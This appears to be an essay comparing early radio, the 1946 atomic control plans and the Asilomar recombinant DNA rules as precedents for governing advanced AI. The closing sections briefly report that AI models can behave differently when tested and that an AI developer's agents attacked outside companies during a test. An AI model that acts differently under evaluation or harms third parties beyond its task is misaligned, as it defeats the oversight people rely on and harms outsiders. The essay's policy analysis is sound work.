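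The historian Susan Douglas places the decisive period much earlier, arguing in *Inventing American Broadcasting* (1987) that the main elements of the American system, including corporate control of the technology, were in place by 1922. The two accounts are partly compatible, because McChesney shows that people still wanted a different system in 1934, and Douglas explains why they were unlikely to get it. Two in five American homes had a radio by 1930, and the networks had a profitable business to defend. If American radio had a critical juncture, it was probably over before most of the reformers had organised.

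### Why Britain built the BBC

Britain started with a stronger law, the Wireless Telegraphy Act of 1904, which gave the Post Office control over every transmitter. When manufacturers applied to broadcast in 1922, officials could therefore refuse them. A Post Office official had recently seen the crowded American airwaves and did not want the same in Britain. The Post Office also did not want to choose between rival companies, so it persuaded them to form one, the British Broadcasting Company. Every household with a radio had to buy a ten-shilling licence, and the company received half the money.

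The economist Ronald Coase later concluded that the Post Office had created this monopoly mainly for administrative convenience. Arguments that a monopoly would produce better programmes came afterwards, chiefly from the company's manager, John Reith. As with Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, officials were not thinking about the large consequences their choice would have.

Two official inquiries followed, and the second recommended a public corporation. The British Broadcasting Corporation took over under a ten-year royal charter on 1 January 1927, less than eight weeks before Congress passed the Radio Act. The manufacturers had little reason to resist, because they had joined the company to sell radio sets. Its rules capped their dividends at 7.5 percent, so the government could buy them out cheaply. The networks that American reformers faced seven years later had far more to lose.

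The BBC had no legal competitor in British television until 1955 or in radio until 1973, and a licence fee still pays for most of its work. Neither Britain nor the United States became noticeably weaker because of its choice of system, so the competition that technological determinists emphasise did little to push them towards the same one. But a public broadcaster was easier to create in Britain, where ministers could use an existing law, than in the United States, where reformers needed a new law and had to get it past an established industry.

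### The plan to put the atom under international ownership

When the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, it showed what an atomic bomb could do to a city. It was much less clear how soon other countries could build one, how useful atomic power would be in peacetime, and whether inspectors could tell a power programme from a weapons programme.

In January 1946 the State Department asked a committee led by the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal for a plan for the international control of atomic energy. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led its consultants. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that the group did not believe inspections would be enough. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb.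 Countries could still build power stations under licence.

International ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise. Only the authority would have been allowed to separate uranium for bombs, so inspectors who found a national plant doing so would not have had to work out what its owner intended. The authority would also have spread its plants among several countries. If the system had collapsed and governments had seized the plants on their territory, no country would have had a decisive lead.

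The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that the authority do its own advanced research, because an agency that only enforced rules might not recognise a new danger. The report was less careful about denaturing, which meant mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element to make it hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists criticised the idea soon after the plan became public, and it never worked as hoped.

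President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and changed it. On 14 June 1946, as Williams (2005) recounts, he told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead." Under his plan, private companies would mine and refine the uranium. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union would also have to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

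Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and then set up committees to supervise the ban. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. At the end of December, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Those abstentions in practice defeated the plan.

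Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, although it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others could go to war without the Security Council's approval. The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two useful cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. He said Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue playing.

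Soviet leaders also had reason to fear what Americans might do with a list of their facilities. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, often a pacifist, argued for threatening war. The atmosphere that made governments willing to consider international ownership of uranium also made preventive nuclear war easier to discuss.

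### How long Americans thought they had

Support for the plan depended partly on how long people expected the American monopoly to last. Sharing control would give up much less if the monopoly was going to end soon anyway than if it would otherwise last for decades.

Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports estimates of how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb, ranging from two years to never. General Leslie Groves, who had run the US wartime bomb programme, gave three different ranges within three months in 1945: seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace, then five to 20, then 15 to 20. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress it might take six years. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted a bomb in about five years, or around 1951. According to War on the Rocks, Truman thought the Soviets would "never" manage it.

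Intelligence agencies made more cautious estimates, but their dates were also too late. An official estimate from October 1946, quoted in a CIA history of the episode, put the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

People with the most secret information often made the least accurate forecasts. Groves knew that the United States and its allies controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and he thought Soviet industry was too backward to overcome the shortage. The shortage did slow the Soviet programme considerably. But Groves had not expected Stalin to force an impoverished country to search for uranium and build the plants regardless of the human suffering, and he seems not to have considered the help Soviet spies were providing.

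Forecasters also rarely said whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile that could threaten American cities. People who had said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1948. Estimates varied so widely that institutions could pick whichever suited them. The new Air Force, which would carry the bombs, preferred short estimates, and the Navy preferred long ones.

A calculation with invented values shows how much the forecast could matter. Suppose the monopoly is worth 5 a year to the United States while it lasts, and the arms race that follows will do 60 of harm whenever it starts. If international control is certain to prevent the arms race, giving up the monopoly for it is worthwhile for anyone who expects the monopoly to end within 12 years. Bethe and Seitz, who expected it to last five years, would give up 25 to avoid 60 of harm, while Groves, who expected 20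 years, would give up 100 to avoid the same harm.

Now suppose control has only a 30 percent chance of working, and the United States loses its monopoly whether or not control works. Control then saves 18 on average, which is less than the 20 that a four-year monopoly is worth, so even someone who correctly predicted the monopoly's length would reject the plan. Better forecasts might have weakened American opposition, but they could not have made the plan attractive to people who expected the Soviet Union to cheat.

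### Was 1946 a real opening?

The rules were unsettled enough that, for a few months, officials seriously discussed giving an international body powers that would have seemed absurd a few years earlier. The preface to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" at control. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better plan would have been enough.

They think failure had several causes, any one of which might have been enough. Stalin had committed to building a bomb by August 1945 and would not accept foreign inspectors. Many American officials valued their nuclear monopoly too much to give it up. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to strike the Soviet Union. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Agreement might have been possible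 only if Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had already been about equally strong.

However, Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the original report and rejected the plan only after Baruch's changes. Oppenheimer called the final version "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". He also thought Washington should have approached the Soviet leadership directly instead of relying on a UN forum. Historians still know less about Soviet decisions than American ones, so they can't rule out that an earlier, more generous offer would have led to progress. On balance, though, it seems that radical ideas could get a hearing in 1946 but had little chance of success.

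Secrecy inside the American government made matters worse, because it kept even military planners from knowing facts their own government had. One war plan from January 1946 assumed that the Air Force had 196 atomic bombs, when the whole country had about seven.

### What governments built instead

The UN commission stopped its work in 1949. Four years later, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which the United States would share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. The proposal led in 1957 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material but does not own the world's supply. By then, prospectors had found that uranium was fairly common, so owning every mine was no longer realistic.

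The programme also spread knowledge that could help countries build weapons. In 1974, India tested its first nuclear explosive, which it had made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons, an outcome the 1946 plans had tried to prevent. Those five promised to pursue disarmament, while the other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, accepted IAEA inspections and received access to civilian technology. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty probably helped limit their spread, although American and Soviet promises to defend their allies also gave many countries less reason to build a bomb.

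International control of nuclear weapons remained possible after 1946, but it was more modest, took another two decades and left the United States and the Soviet Union with tens of thousands of warheads. Inspections also improved after they failed in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that the country had run a secret weapons programme while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA later obtained wider rights of access in countries that agreed to them.

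### Biologists agree to stop

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to move genes between species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. *A Controversy On Tape* lists the questions that nobody could answer with confidence: whether such organisms could endanger public health, whether it was ethical to move genes across species, and whether the technique would lead to the genetic engineering of people.

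Many of the researchers were biochemists, who had less experience with dangerous organisms than microbiologists did. Some scientists thought the worries were exaggerated. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told an earlier meeting that precautions would slow cancer research and that "it behooves us to accept some risk."

In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from animal viruses. Researchers seem to have complied. The following February, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether and how to resume.

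The scientists at the meeting agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated danger, as *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* explains. Physical barriers ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms. Biological barriers included weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so an accident would probably be harmless. Lawyers there also warned the scientists that people they harmed could sue, which may have made caution more appealing.

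The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. It prohibited some experiments, including any release of the new organisms into the environment, and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment. The guidelines bound only NIH-funded research, but that included most university work. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape the rules in both Europe and the United States, so the process was less American than many accounts suggest.

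### How the guidelines loosened

Researchers then tested their fears. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even by accident. Researchers also put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. The DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the start of 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most routine experiments or allowed them with minimal precautions.

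The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA are a good example of rules that people could revise as they learned. The NIH could change them without a new law, and scientists could study the danger in sealed laboratories without exposing the public. Several bills introduced in Congress in 1977 and 1978 would have written stricter rules into law, but none passed. If one had passed, loosening those rules would have required another act of Congress.

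The early precautions may have prevented a disaster, so the absence of one does not prove that they were unnecessary. On that question, the experiments of the late 1970s are better evidence than the safety record, because they tested some of the feared events directly.

### Who was not at Asilomar

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy in private. They had decided by themselves when to stop and start again, although others would share the risk. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later admission that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Their restraint therefore protected their own freedom as well as the public.

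The organisers also left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. That made agreement easier, because participants could focus on questions they knew how to study. But it postponed questions on which scientists had no special authority, and some of these are still unresolved.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to examine them. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research continue under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's, and the council agreed. This suggests that Berg's colleagues had exaggerated the danger of asking the public, at least in a city full of universities.

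*Governing with public engagement* describes a better legacy for Asilomar. American advisory committees that followed from the meeting established a practice of moving carefully from laboratory and animal studies to human trials, with opportunities for public review. The institutions Asilomar encouraged became more open, though the meeting may have been too narrow.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The treaty banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined but secretly expanded its weapons programme, using the new genetic techniques. Biologists had managed to restrain this technology in their own laboratories, but it was much harder to control among governments that suspected one another and could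 gain from cheating.

### How far these cases resemble AI

The cases differ in several ways that affect how much people could achieve:

| | Radio | Nuclear energy | Recombinant DNA | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | One national government | The United States and the Soviet Union | A small research community | A few companies and at least two governments |
| Rivalry | Mostly between companies | Extreme, between states | For scientific credit, and later profit | Strong between both companies and states |
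| Learning safely | Easy, by trying different systems | Possible for reactors, but not for nuclear war | Mostly possible in sealed laboratories | Possible for some harms, but models can behave differently in tests |
| Cost of reversal | Rose quickly as audiences and networks grew | Very high once both sides had bombs | Low for the guidelines, potentially high for an escaped organism | Low for an unreleased model, very high for a published one |

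Writers on AI have discussed nuclear energy more than the other two technologies. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that look for lessons in it. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it, that software is hard to detect, and that governments don't agree about its dangers as they did after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can be valuable even where the technologies differ. It might show, for example, that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for AI. This is reasonable for individual policies, but it makes the comparison hard to fault, since both similarities and differences count in its favour.

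Some researchers want to copy nuclear institutions more directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA as one of the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. But the superpowers agreed on that treaty only after each had become able to destroy the other. According to one study Hatz reviews, a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share a view of what would make their rivalry stable. The study also warns that a rival will reject any proposal that locks in one country's lead, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. American restrictions on chip exports to China are open to the same objection.

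Advanced chips are the closest equivalent of uranium, because AI companies need large numbers of them and few factories can make them. The early nuclear record suggests that controlling a scarce input can delay others, but perhaps for less time than supporters of such controls expect. Groves's near-monopoly of uranium slowed the Soviet programme but did not give the United States the 15 or 20 years he had predicted. Chips are also harder to track than radioactive material, and anyone who steals a trained model can copy it without owning the chips that trained it.

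Forecasting is harder with AI too. Gordin points out that the Americans had to predict when one known rival would build one device whose workings they already understood, and almost all of them still expected it later than it came. People who predict AGI disagree about what it is, and companies now keep the secrets, as armies did in the 1940s. An international agreement that depends on everyone accepting the same date is therefore unlikely to succeed. AI developers also do not know at what point their systems would become dangerous, whereas negotiators in 1946 knew what they had to prevent.

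Recombinant DNA is a more hopeful comparison, and AI researchers have invited it. In 2017 a group of them met at Asilomar and published principles for developing AI safely. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Thousands of people signed it, but the leading companies did not pause.

Biologists in 1974 were in an easier position than AI developers are now. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, public money paid for most of them, and hardly anyone was yet earning a profit. A scientist who ignored the letter risked his reputation and later his grant, whereas an AI company that pauses risks losing customers and investors to a rival. AI developers also have no containment as reliable as a sealed laboratory, as OpenAI discovered when its agents attacked outside companies during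 a test. Until they do, tests of how dangerous a system is may themselves be dangerous.

Radio gets less attention in debates about AI than nuclear energy or recombinant DNA, probably because people didn't fear it would kill them. But it may be the best guide to the choices a single country can make about who owns AI and who pays for it. A legislature can fund a public AI service or reserve computing power for universities without a treaty, just as Britain could create the BBC without other countries' permission. Timing still matters, because AI companies already have much more to defend than British radio manufacturers had in 1926.

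American educators got a second chance in 1945, when the Federal Communications Commission opened a new band for FM radio and reserved 20 of its 100 channels for non-commercial stations, many of which later carried public radio. The reformers had failed to take channels from established broadcasters in 1934, but nobody yet owned the new FM channels.
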